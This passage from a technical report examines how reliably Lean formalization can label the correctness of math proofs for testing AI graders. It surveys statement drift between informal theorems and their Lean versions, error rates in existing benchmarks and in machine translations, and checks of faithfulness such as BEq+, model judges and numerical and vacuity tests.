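The formal labels did not help on every benchmark. On ProcessBench, the LeanPRM version scored 74.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.3, while the PRM800K version scored 83.0. Each score is the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of a grader's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is more lenient than LeanPRM about missing justifications. Experts marked the earliest error in each of 3,400 model-written solutions, and counted a missing justification only if it affected the solution's validity. LeanPRM's labels mark the first unjustified step, even if it is true. If a solution correctly says that a sequence is increasing but doesn't explain why, a grader trained on LeanPRM will tend to flag that sentence, and ProcessBench will count the flag as a mistake.

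Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this explains most of the gap. In a longer training run, they counted how often the model flagged a step earlier than the ProcessBench experts did, and the count rose from 158 to 236 to 379. This fits their explanation, but the training data also changed during the run, and nobody has checked whether the early flags fell on true but unjustified steps. The PRM800K version may also have had an advantage because its training data resembles ProcessBench's short solutions.

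In a separate experiment, training on formal labels did improve a model's score on ProcessBench. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues describe the FoVer project, for which they labelled about 40,000 steps written in formal notation. After training on these steps, the model Qwen 2.5 7B was better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones in ProcessBench's prose solutions. Its score rose from 75.9 to 85.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

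FoVer's measure may partly explain the different result. It depends only on whether a grader scores correct steps higher than incorrect ones, so it doesn't change if the grader becomes uniformly stricter. LeanPRM's ProcessBench score depends on the threshold at which the grader marks a step incorrect.

The same problem affects the error rates of any grader. The grader from the start of this report read 60 valid and 40 invalid proofs and had a false accept rate of 25%. Suppose that 20 of the valid proofs contain a true step without enough justification, and that the grader accepted 19 of them. A strict rule would count those 20 proofs as invalid. With the same verdicts, the grader's false accepts would then rise from 10 of 40 invalid proofs to 29 of 60, or 48%.

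Benchmarks with human labels also need conventions for what counts as correct. Hard2Verify is about as strict as LeanPRM, giving no credit to a step that rests on an unsupported claim or an earlier mistake. This may be one reason why training on LeanPRM improved scores on Hard2Verify more than scores on ProcessBench. IMO-GradingBench puts solutions with only minor errors in a category called "Almost", worth 6 points out of 7. About a quarter of its solutions are in this category, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted them all as invalid. A grader that accepts solutions with minor errors therefore scores lower than it would if 6 points counted as valid.

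Zheng and colleagues gave each ProcessBench solution to three experts and added up to two more if they disagreed. They dropped about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed. The remaining solutions are probably easier to grade, which would raise every grader's score. LeanPRM has no expert vote, so it can keep a proof that experts would disagree about, as long as the proof passes the automatic checks.

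### Why there are so few studies

Researchers who test graders have usually preferred expert marks because they did not trust the translation into Lean. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts mark 435 model-written proofs and described automatic translation into formal languages as brittle and extremely challenging. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) calls human labels "hard to circumvent" because judging informal proofs is often subjective. Translation has improved much since these papers appeared, but published comparisons do not yet reflect this.

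Other recent work combines Lean and proof grading differently. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) uses correct and deliberately faulty Lean proofs to test how well models judge code. Performance on it may be weak evidence of how well they read prose. LeanSide, a system for undergraduates by Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), translates a student's proof into Lean and turns the result into feedback in plain language. Because Lean is part of that grader, it cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

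*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to help GPT-5.4 find the first error in a proof, and measured the result against labels that experts had verified. Lean raised the share of proofs on which GPT-5.4's judgment exactly matched the label from 72.3% to 81.4% on 350 olympiad problems, and from 75.0% to 84.5% on 200 university-level ones.

GPT-5.4's scores without Lean's help offer a rough check on LeanPRM-Bench. GPT-5.4 was exactly right only if it found the first faulty step or recognized that there was none. Graders on LeanPRM-Bench have much the same task, since every step after the first error automatically counts as incorrect. Without Lean, GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% and 75.0% against expert-verified labels, and the four commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3% against formal labels. The models and the proofs were different, so the similar range could be a coincidence.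 A direct test would have experts and Lean label the same proofs and then score the same graders against both sets of labels.

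## How often does the formal statement say something different from the original?

Every formal label assumes that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem. Researchers who audited three collections of Lean statements found mistakes in 22% to about 40% of the statements. Current models make mistakes less often than that when translating competition problems, but research mathematics remains difficult to translate because a theorem's meaning can depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

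Kevin Buzzard gives a short example on Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is at least 3. This Lean statement looks like a translation of it:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

But Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and easy to disprove in Lean. A pipeline that uses this statement will label even a correct proof of the theorem "invalid" and count a grader's acceptance of that proof as a false accept.

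### The main kinds of drift

Statement drift is a difference in meaning between a theorem and its formal statement. Most of the examples below come from two papers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) checks the Lean statements in miniF2F, a standard collection of 488 competition and textbook problems. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for drift in statements that models translated.

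| Kind of drift | Original | Lean version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong domain | Fermat's Last Theorem, for positive integers | `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | False |
| Dropped hypothesis | If V has finite dimension, every injective linear map from V to V is surjective | `(f : V →ₗ[K] V) (hf : Function.Injective f) : Function.Surjective f` | False |
| Wrong definition | If the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 | `(h₀ : r^(1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r^(1/3 : ℝ) = 3) : r^3 + 1/r^3 = 5778` | False |
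| Weakened goal | The maximum of a certain expression is 112 | `a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c ≤ 112` | Too easy |
| Added hypothesis | Solve an equation that contains fractions | `(h₁ : x^2 - 10*x - 29 ≠ 0)` | Slightly easier |
| Changed quantifiers | If a and b satisfy condition H, then a = −256 | `∃ a b, H a b → a = -256` | True for any number |
| Vacuous claim | Find f(2023), given an equation that f satisfies | `{f : ℕ → ℕ} (h : ∀ n > 0, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d * f (n / d) = 1)` | True for any number |

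If the formal statement is false, a valid proof of the original can be marked wrong. The formal statement in the second row is false because it omits the condition that V has finite dimension. A counterexample is the map on infinite sequences that puts a 0 in front and shifts everything else along, which is injective but not surjective. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks, describes a Lean statement that omits the same condition.

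The formal statement in the third row is wrong because Mathlib defines powers differently from how they are taught in school. In school, the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers to fit with the complex numbers, so `(-8)^(1/3 : ℝ)` is 1. The equation in the hypothesis therefore has negative solutions, for which r³ + 1/r³ is negative, not 5778. Ospanov and colleagues confirmed the mistake by proving a counterexample in Lean.

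An invalid proof can pass if the Lean statement is easier to prove than the original problem. In the fourth row, a, m and c are natural numbers that add up to 12. To show that the maximum is 112, a solution must prove that the expression never exceeds 112 and that some choice of numbers reaches it, such as 4, 4 and 4. The Lean statement includes only the upper bound. A careful grader will reject a proof of the bound alone as incomplete. But that proof can be formalized in full, and it proves the Lean statement, so the pipeline labels it "valid" and counts the correct rejection as a false reject.

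Dropping a condition from a theorem's assumptions can make it harder to prove, because it has to cover more cases, while dropping one from what it must produce can make it easier, because there is less to prove. Lin and colleagues give an example of the easier kind, a problem that asks for the quotient when x⁶ − 3 is divided by x + 1. The remainder has to be a constant, but the Lean version allowed any polynomial. Every quotient then works, since the remainder can be whatever is left over, and Lean accepted both 1 and 2 as the answer.

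In the row on quantifiers, the statement should cover all a and b that satisfy H, but the Lean version needs only one pair for which "if H, then a = −256" is true. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. H requires a cubic equation to have three positive roots, and it fails when a and b are both 0. That pair makes the Lean statement true whatever number replaces −256, so Lean accepted −258 as well as the correct −256.

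The last row shows how a wrong domain can make a claim vacuous. Setting n = 1 in the equation gives f(1) = 1, and setting n = 2 gives f(2) + 2f(1) = 1, so f(2) must be −1. But the Lean version allows f to take only natural number values, so no such function exists. Lean can prove anything from contradictory assumptions, including a false step of an informal argument or the negation of a true one, so the label may depend on whether the pipeline first tries to prove the step or its negation.

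The added hypothesis does much less harm. The original problem has a fraction with denominator x² − 10x − 29, and the Lean version adds the assumption that the denominator is not zero. Ospanov and colleagues count this as a simplification because a theorem-proving model no longer has to derive it. A human reader would take it for granted, and few graders would reject a solution for leaving it out.

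*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a Google DeepMind collection of Lean statements, sorts these mistakes by cause instead. Some come from Lean's syntax, such as a missing pair of brackets. Others come from its conventions. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and their subtraction stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. Sometimes the translator misrepresents the text, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. Other mistakes are already in the source, either because the theorem may have picked up a typo when it was copied from one paper to another or because the original author may have made a mistake. In those cases, even a literal translation gives a theorem that nobody intended.

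### Error rates in existing collections

In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues audited ProofNet, a set of 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. Other researchers had converted its formal statements from Lean 3 to Lean 4 with few changes. Poiroux and colleagues checked the Lean 4 statements in three rounds. In each round they read every statement, ran a theorem-proving model and inspected its proofs for signs that it had exploited a flaw in the statement, and searched by computer for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. They found mistakes in 118 entries (31.8%) and released a corrected version called ProofNet#.

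The corrected version still contained errors. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) had a model translate that version's 186 test problems and compared the translations with the reference statements. In two cases the translation was right and the reference was wrong.

One of these exercises asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never an integer. The reference instead adds up n copies of 1/(n + 2), which gives n/(n + 2). When n is at least 1, this lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the result is trivial. When n = 0, the sum is 0, which is an integer, so the statement as written is false.

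The other exercise is about zero divisors, which are polynomials whose product with some nonzero polynomial is 0. A polynomial p is a zero divisor exactly when b · p = 0 for some nonzero constant b. The reference replaces "p is a zero divisor" with "p divides 0", which is true of every polynomial. It therefore implies that such a b exists for every p, which is false for p = 1. A pipeline that used either reference could refute it and would then label every valid solution "invalid".

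Two errors in 186 is a minimum, because Dai and colleagues were not auditing the references. They noticed these two only because good translations repeatedly failed to match the references.

Ospanov and colleagues found a higher rate in miniF2F. They compared all 488 problems with their Lean statements by hand and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. When they also counted faults in the English versions, more than half of the problems had a mismatch. They classed 88 statements as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified, and found 16 that were unprovable.

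Drift had therefore made about ten times as many problems easier as it had made impossible. One likely reason is that researchers notice when no model can prove a statement, and some had already repaired five such problems. Nobody has the same reason to check a statement that is easy to prove. If other collections are similar, undetected drift will more often cause invalid proofs to be accepted than valid ones to be rejected.

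The 40% figure overstates the risk of wrong labels because Ospanov and colleagues wanted a fair test of theorem-proving models and so counted harmless changes such as the nonzero denominator. But many of the simplifications removed real mathematical content. The model Goedel-V2 proved 31 of the 36 excessively simplified problems in one half of the collection, and 19 after Ospanov and colleagues restored the missing content.

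Even serious drift does not always produce a wrong label. If the formal statement is easier than the original theorem, a valid proof of the original usually proves it too, so the proof's label stays correct. An invalid proof gets a wrong label only if the drift removes the part that the proof gets wrong. A false formal statement is worse because, if somebody refutes it, every valid proof of the theorem can be labeled invalid.

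### Error rates in new machine translations

A labelling pipeline usually uses a language model to make a new translation of each theorem, so the model's error rate matters more than the quality of old benchmarks. Dai and colleagues measured this error rate for DeepSeek V4-Pro, using Claude Opus 4.7 to compare each translation with the reference. On the first attempt at ProofNet#, 111 of 186 statements compiled, and 16 of those 111 (14%) differed in meaning from the reference. On miniF2F, 24 of the 187 statements that compiled (13%) differed.

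They also tried sending Lean's error messages back to the model so it could repair its translation. After up to three retries, 141 ProofNet# statements compiled, and 10 of them (7%) differed from the reference. Two of those 10 are the cases described above where the reference is faulty. The retries removed 14 of the original 16 errors, but 8 new ones appeared.

Lin and colleagues measured drift without a reference statement, using 626 competition problems that each have a single correct answer. Like Bourigault and colleagues, they counted a translation as bad if two different answers to the same problem both had Lean proofs. For example, one problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation asked only for a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted 6 as well as 3.

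This method exposed as unfaithful 5.4% of the statements written by three open translation models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, it exposed at least one faulty statement for 1.8% of the problems. Both figures are minimums, because the method misses unfaithful statements that have only one provable answer and can only catch statements for which the theorem-proving models find proofs. The theorem-proving models found a proof for just 46% of the open translators' statements.

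Drift was more common among the statements with a proof: the 5.4% of all statements is about 12% of those for which Lean accepted an answer. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition, Lean accepted an answer for 23.9% of the statements, but 11.7% of the statements were demonstrably unfaithful, so about half of the apparent successes depended on a wrong translation.

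This happens because drift often makes a problem easier, and easier problems are more likely to be proved. A pipeline that labels proofs only when it finds a formal proof will therefore keep a disproportionate share of the drifted statements. The effect is probably smaller with better theorem provers. Lin and colleagues used models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which fail on many hard problems even when the translation is faithful.

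### Translating a problem together with a wrong answer

Faulty solutions often end in a wrong answer, and a pipeline may have to include that answer when it translates the problem. A translator might then change the problem to make the answer correct, much as a silent repair changes an argument. If so, drift would be most common for invalid solutions, where it would hide the graders' mistakes.

Lin and colleagues had the three open models translate each problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with an incorrect one. They then replaced the answer in both Lean statements with a blank and tried the same eight candidate answers in each, one correct and seven incorrect. The table shows how many statements were found unfaithful because Lean accepted two different answers.

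| Prover used for the test | Translated with the correct answer | Translated with an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 4.1% | 3.2% |

This kind of drift was no more common with wrong answers and, if anything, slightly less common. Lin and colleagues conclude that a pipeline can build its formal statement from any candidate answer that compiles.

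This result offers limited reassurance about measuring graders, because the test would miss a translator that changed a problem so that only the wrong answer was provable. Lean would still accept just one answer. A wrong answer might cause this kind of drift. The incorrect answers were also artificial, since Lin and colleagues made them by changing the correct answer, for example by adding a random number. A wrong answer that follows from a plausible misreading of the problem might be more likely to cause drift, because the same misreading would justify the changed translation.

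Their other experiments give a rough idea of how often drift leads to a wrong label. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the translator and four small models proposed the answers, between 0.7% and 1.2% of the answers that Lean accepted were incorrect. This rate is low, but it applies to final answers on competition problems, most of which come from the relatively easy MATH-500 set.

### Why research mathematics is harder

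A Lean expert can usually tell whether a short statement matches its original, as with the Fermat example. In research mathematics, a statement may be a few lines long but use concepts that Mathlib does not yet contain. Somebody then has to define them in Lean, and a mistake in any definition changes the theorem.

Buzzard describes an attempt to add the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, to the Formal Conjectures collection. Even without a proof, the statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. That code has to define, among other things, the cycle class map, which Mathlib lacks.

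Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it. The file with the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the infinite families. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions carefully.

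Even a very low error rate adds up over 5,600 lines. If each line had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that changed the theorem's meaning, and the mistakes were independent, there would be about a 43% chance of at least one such mistake.

According to Buzzard, the strongest evidence that the classification statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false and so unprovable. But a proof only rules out mistakes that make the theorem false. If a definition also let in groups that do not belong, the list would still include every simple group, and the weaker theorem would still be provable.

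*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) provides the best available measurement for research mathematics. It formalized 50 statements from papers in that journal in Lean and reviewed them by hand. It then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to search for mistakes, and checked what the models reported. Despite the human review, 11 of the 50 Lean statements (22%) were wrong. These were corrected before the dataset was published. By October 2, 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 corrected statements. The proofs show that those 40 statements are true, but they could still be weaker than the originals.

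In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and the theorem was false without it. A faithful translation of such a theorem is also false, and Lean could refute it. The proof would then count as "invalid" in the table of outcomes given earlier, although most referees would readily supply the missing assumption. Before scoring a grader on such a paper, researchers have to decide whether to judge the theorem as printed or as the author evidently meant it.

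Buzzard looked at 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026 and counted around 38 (13%) in which the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete. Anyone who labeled the whole paper "valid" because the code compiled would be certifying a main theorem that Lean had never checked.

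## How is faithfulness checked, and how often is the check wrong?

No method can certify that a Lean statement means the same as a theorem written in ordinary language. Researchers can catch many mistakes before they cause wrong labels, but in 2026 tests, about 2% to 9% of the statements that passed the best checks were still unfaithful.

### Compilation

Compiling a statement in Lean shows only that it is well formed. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how many mistakes this leaves undetected. They gave an agent based on GPT-5.2 access to a search tool and Lean's error messages, and had it translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of those (27%) did not state the original theorem.

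Error messages improve a translator's compile rate more than its accuracy. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and a pair of model judges, described below, accepted 45 of them. With error messages it produced 203, of which the judges accepted 127, so the number of rejected statements rose from 9 to 76. A long run is a sign that the translation may be unfaithful. When the agent had error messages, the judges accepted 83% of the translations it finished in one or two steps, but only 11% of those that took 19 steps or more.

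The gap between how many translations compile and how many are faithful is also large for newer systems and harder material. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Turing Agent*, 2026) tested their system on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its translations compiled, but only about 57% to 62% were faithful.

### Proving equivalence to a reference

If researchers already have a Lean statement that they trust, Lean can compare a new translation with it. BEq+, a program by Poiroux and colleagues, tries to prove each statement from the other. Take the earlier theorem that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd integer n:

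```
theorem ref  (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n)    : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1
theorem cand (n : ℤ) (hn : ¬ Even n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1
```

Here `ref` is the trusted reference and `cand` is the new translation, which says "not even" instead of "odd". To derive `cand` from `ref`, BEq+ has up to three strategies:

1. It searches for a one-line proof that uses `ref`. This probably fails, because `ref` requires `Odd n` and only `¬ Even n` is available.
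2. It applies `ref` to the goal. The conclusions match, so all that remains is to prove `Odd n`. Standard tactics can do this from `¬ Even n`, which completes this direction.
3. If that had failed, it would have tried to establish the conclusion of `ref` as an intermediate fact and derive the goal from it.

BEq+ then derives `ref` from `cand` in the same way, so it counts the two statements as equivalent. If the translator had left out `hn`, the second strategy would require a proof that an arbitrary integer is odd, and BEq+ would rightly fail.

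BEq+ can also fail on a faithful translation, so a failed search doesn't show that the translation is wrong. The statement `8 ∣ (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 - 1`, for every integer k, expresses the same theorem as `ref`. But to derive `ref` from it, BEq+ would have to unpack the definition of "odd" to find k, and its fixed list of tactics may not be able to do that.

Any two true theorems are logically equivalent, so Lean could prove each one without using the other. Poiroux and colleagues therefore restrict the one-line search to proofs of each statement that use the other.

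BEq+ certified 48.3% of the 1,142 faithful translations in ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 hand-labelled machine translations of ProofNet exercises, and 98.0% of its certificates were correct. These figures imply that about 11 unfaithful translations received a certificate and that nearly one in five of the translations without a certificate were faithful.

BEq+ is still good for comparing translators, because it misses faithful translations from all of them. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, its scores correlated at 0.97 with accuracy as judged by people, compared with 0.66 for compile rates.

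BEq+ has limited direct use for labelling proofs, because if a problem already has a trusted Lean statement, the pipeline can use that statement. BEq+ is more useful for estimating a translator's error rate on problems with reference Lean statements before researchers use the translator on problems without them. The estimate is only as reliable as the references, and the corrected version of ProofNet still contained mistakes.

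### Model judges

When researchers have no reference translation to compare against, they usually show a language model the original text and its formal translation and ask whether they match. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded the faithfulness of every translation from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9.

Zhang and colleagues then compared these verdicts with human ones. One expert read a random sample of the agent's accepted translations, and three other reviewers read all the rejected translations that compiled. These three also read 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic.

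| Translator | Accepted translations that people found faithful | Rejected translations that people found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 67 of 70 | 54 of 67 |
| Aristotle | 44 of 46 | 10 of 13 |

By these counts, the judges accepted about 9% of the agent's unfaithful translations that compiled and rejected about 9% of the faithful ones. The Aristotle sample is too small for a useful estimate, since only 6 of its compiling translations were unfaithful.

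The second judge, Gemini, rejected only 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems tested. Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Model judges can be much less reliable on advanced mathematics. *ProofPatch* (2026) reports that a model judge was correct on 84.5% of 1,487 statements, but only 40 of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged as unfaithful were in fact unfaithful.

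### When translators improve and judges do not

GPT-5.2 also judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 that compiled. Zhang and colleagues had Opus 5.5 review these rejections using Lean, then had GPT-6.1 Sol check the review. The two reviewing models attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors. They attributed 32 to errors in GPT-5.2's judgement, 11 to faults in the original statements, and 7 to both.

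This review has obvious weaknesses. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and when Zhang and colleagues tried the same procedure on rejections that people had labelled, it missed about one translation error in six. So they also used Lean to check what they could without relying on a model's opinion:

- In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one new model's translation and rejected the other's, but Lean proved the two equivalent. One pair had identical text and received grades of 10 and 2.
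- In four cases, Lean refuted the reason that GPT-5.2 gave for its rejection.
- In four cases, Lean proved the rejected translation equivalent to one that human reviewers had accepted.

Together, the groups cover 15 of the 54 rejections, and some cases fall into more than one group. The proofs show that GPT-5.2 was inconsistent or gave a false reason, but they do not fully establish that the rejected translations were faithful, because two equivalent statements can both differ from the original.

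The judge, GPT-5.2, repeated most of its mistakes when it graded each rejected translation five more times. Of the 50 translations whose rejection the review did not blame on the translator, 37 stayed rejected. In a separate test on 16 rejected translations that people considered faithful, giving the judge the relevant Mathlib definitions did not help. It accepted the same 8 with and without them.

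Even a judge whose error rates stay the same will look worse as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues give this formula for the share of rejections that are correct:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose m and f are both 10%. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of the rejections are correct, because the faithful translations that the judge wrongly rejects far outnumber the unfaithful translations.

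The judge's acceptances also become more reliable. The share of accepted translations that are unfaithful is em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)), which falls from about 4.5% to about 0.1% in the same example. A pipeline that discards rejected statements can therefore have very accurate labels, but it loses a tenth of the faithful statements. The lost statements may not be a random sample, since GPT-5.2 often rejected correct translations that expressed a theorem in an unusual way.

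### Mechanical checks

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) defines the accepted-error rate as the share of accepted statements that are wrong. Mei and Douglas tried to reduce it by combining model judges with two mechanical checks. A statement passes only if none of the checks finds a problem.

GPT-5.5 judges faithfulness by comparing the Lean statement directly with the original. In a separate check, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the comments in the code, and GPT-5.5 compares the translation with the original.

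The numerical check picks values for the variables and calculates both sides of a formula. It catches errors such as a wrong sign, but it works only for statements that a computer can evaluate. It can also miss an error that occurs at a single point, or a Lean statement that covers fewer cases than the original.

The vacuity check looks for statements that are true for trivial reasons. Once a theorem has a proof, a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other. The program also tests whether a trivial tactic proves the statement.

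This check caught an error in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The original lists the zeros in one quadrant of the complex plane in order of distance from 0. The Lean version lists them by increasing real part, which is impossible because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. All the model judges accepted the Lean version.

Mei and Douglas collected 1,810 pairs of informal and Lean statements, but only 1,189 are labelled as correct or incorrect. These come from their own library of special functions (471), ProofNet (367) and the *Beyond Compilation* textbooks (351). The table shows the accepted-error rate on each set, and its last column shows the downside of caution on ProofNet.

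| Method | Special functions | ProofNet | Textbooks | Correct ProofNet statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% | 14.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% | 21.4% | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% | 12.6% | 4.0% | 27.6% |
| FormalAlign | 42.1% | 80.0% | 35.3% | 97.5% |

LeanScorer splits a statement into components and has a language model judge each one. *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model, also called FormalAlign, to score how well a Lean translation matches the original text. The score is the average of the probability the model assigns to the Lean text, given the original, and the similarity between its internal representations of the two texts. Mei and Douglas used only the probability, so a correct translation in an unfamiliar form may get a low score. Lu and colleagues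 tested their model on artificial errors, such as a changed constant or exponent, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

On ProofNet, 80% of the statements FormalAlign accepted were wrong, but that figure is misleading on its own. FormalAlign accepted only 20 statements, and the 16 wrong ones are about 8% of the 204 incorrect statements in the set, close to the 7% that the combined checks let through. Its accepted-error rate was much higher than theirs because it also rejected almost every correct statement. Reports of an accepted-error rate therefore need to include the share of correct statements that the method rejects.

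The combined checks have the lowest accepted-error rate on every set, but two of the comparisons are weak. GPT-5.2 labelled the textbook set, so the 1.9% mostly measures disagreement with another model. The special-function set favours the combined checks, because 76 of its 289 incorrect statements are past errors that the numerical or vacuity check originally found.

ProofNet is a fairer test. According to the breakdown by Mei and Douglas, the mechanical checks caught only three incorrect statements there that the model judges had missed. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.5 alone must therefore have come from translating the Lean back into English. The vacuity check could not run in full because the ProofNet statements have no proofs.

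The numerical check can also expose false theorems in the source. It flagged 41 textbook statements labeled "correct", and expert review found a defect in all of them, usually in the original text. For example, one text gives a bound for certain polynomials that fails for the function eᶻ. The Lean version translates this statement faithfully, so it is also false. A pipeline that treats every numerical failure as a translation error will misclassify cases like this one.

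### Scoring separate properties

A single overall verdict does not show which part of a translation is wrong. *Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model answer separate questions about nine properties, such as whether the quantifiers, constants and operators match. It combines the answers with Lean's check of whether the statement is well formed into a weighted score.

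To test the score, two people each ranked three translations of 100 statements. Their rankings were the same for 38% of the miniF2F statements and 22% of the ProofNet statements. On miniF2F, GPT-4.1-mini matched the two people's rankings in 40% and 38% of cases when it used the nine questions, but in only 22% and 26% when it gave one overall score. The separate questions helped, but matching people as often as they match each other is a low standard here, because the two people disagreed on most statements.

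A weighted score is also a poor basis for labeling proofs, because a high average can hide a serious mismatch. For example, a translation can have the right constants and operators but put "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. One serious mismatch should be enough to reject the translation.

Judges can disagree even on narrower questions. *FormalScience* (2026) compared about 6,000 pairs of yes-or-no verdicts by GPT-4.1-mini and a smaller model on three properties. The correlations were only 0.28 to 0.37, and the smaller model was stricter.

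In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) study what happens when a system uses such imperfect checks to revise its translations. They divide correctness into four parts, including the statement's faithfulness, and check each without a reference. They prove that, for a fixed series of attempts, a check's two error rates limit how much adding that check can change the share of results that pass but are wrong. When a check wrongly rejects a correct translation, the system revises it and may keep a worse version.

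### Expert reading

Researchers use expert verdicts to test the other methods, but experts also disagree. In *Beyond Compilation*, the judges rejected 67 translations by the GPT-5.2 agent. One reviewer considered 22 of these faithful, while another considered only 8 of 62 faithful.

In one case, three reviewers disagreed about the Lean version of a theorem on matrix groups. In the original, a nonempty set of real square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks almost the same, and one reviewer gave it 10 out of 10. The other two gave it 5 and 2 because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix then satisfies the assumptions but does not contain the identity. A reader has to know both the mathematics and Mathlib's conventions to notice this.

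A majority vote reduces such mistakes but does not eliminate them. Lean checks showed that the majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One left out the assumption that a ≤ b, without which the theorem is false. ProofNetVerif's human labels contain similar errors. *ProofPatch* identifies two translations of a number theory exercise that are labeled "faithful" but are false when n = 0.

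Statements from research projects can also differ from the texts they translate. The 621 pairs without labels in *Beyond LLM Judge* come from six such projects. Mei and Douglas had experts review the statements that their checks flagged. The experts found defects in 205 of them, mostly in the translation, and another 149 flags were false alarms.

### Why the reading error belongs beside the grader's score

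Judges disagree more when one of the texts is informal. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), two models judged 9,022 translations against a reference statement in Lean and against the original prose. They agreed on 94.0% of the comparisons with the Lean reference but only 83.2% of those with the prose. Both accepted 25.8% of the translations when comparing them with the reference, but one accepted 30.0% and the other 22.7% when comparing them with the prose.

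Every method of confirming faithfulness ends with a person or model reading informal text, except checking equivalence to a trusted reference, and somebody had to compare that reference with the original before it could be trusted. Mechanical checks can rule out some errors, but a true, non-trivial statement can still be the wrong theorem.

Formal labels therefore still depend on a reader that can make mistakes, as the graders can. But comparing two versions of a theorem is usually easier than checking a long proof. This advantage is smaller in research mathematics, where the reader may have to check thousands of lines of definitions.

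Errors in the faithfulness check matter most when the grader is accurate. Suppose that 4% of the statements that pass the check are unfaithful and that half of these lead to a wrong label. Even a perfect grader would then disagree with 2% of the labels. Wrong labels could account for up to two thirds of the apparent mistakes of a grader that disagrees with 3% of the labels, but at most a tenth if it disagrees with 20%.

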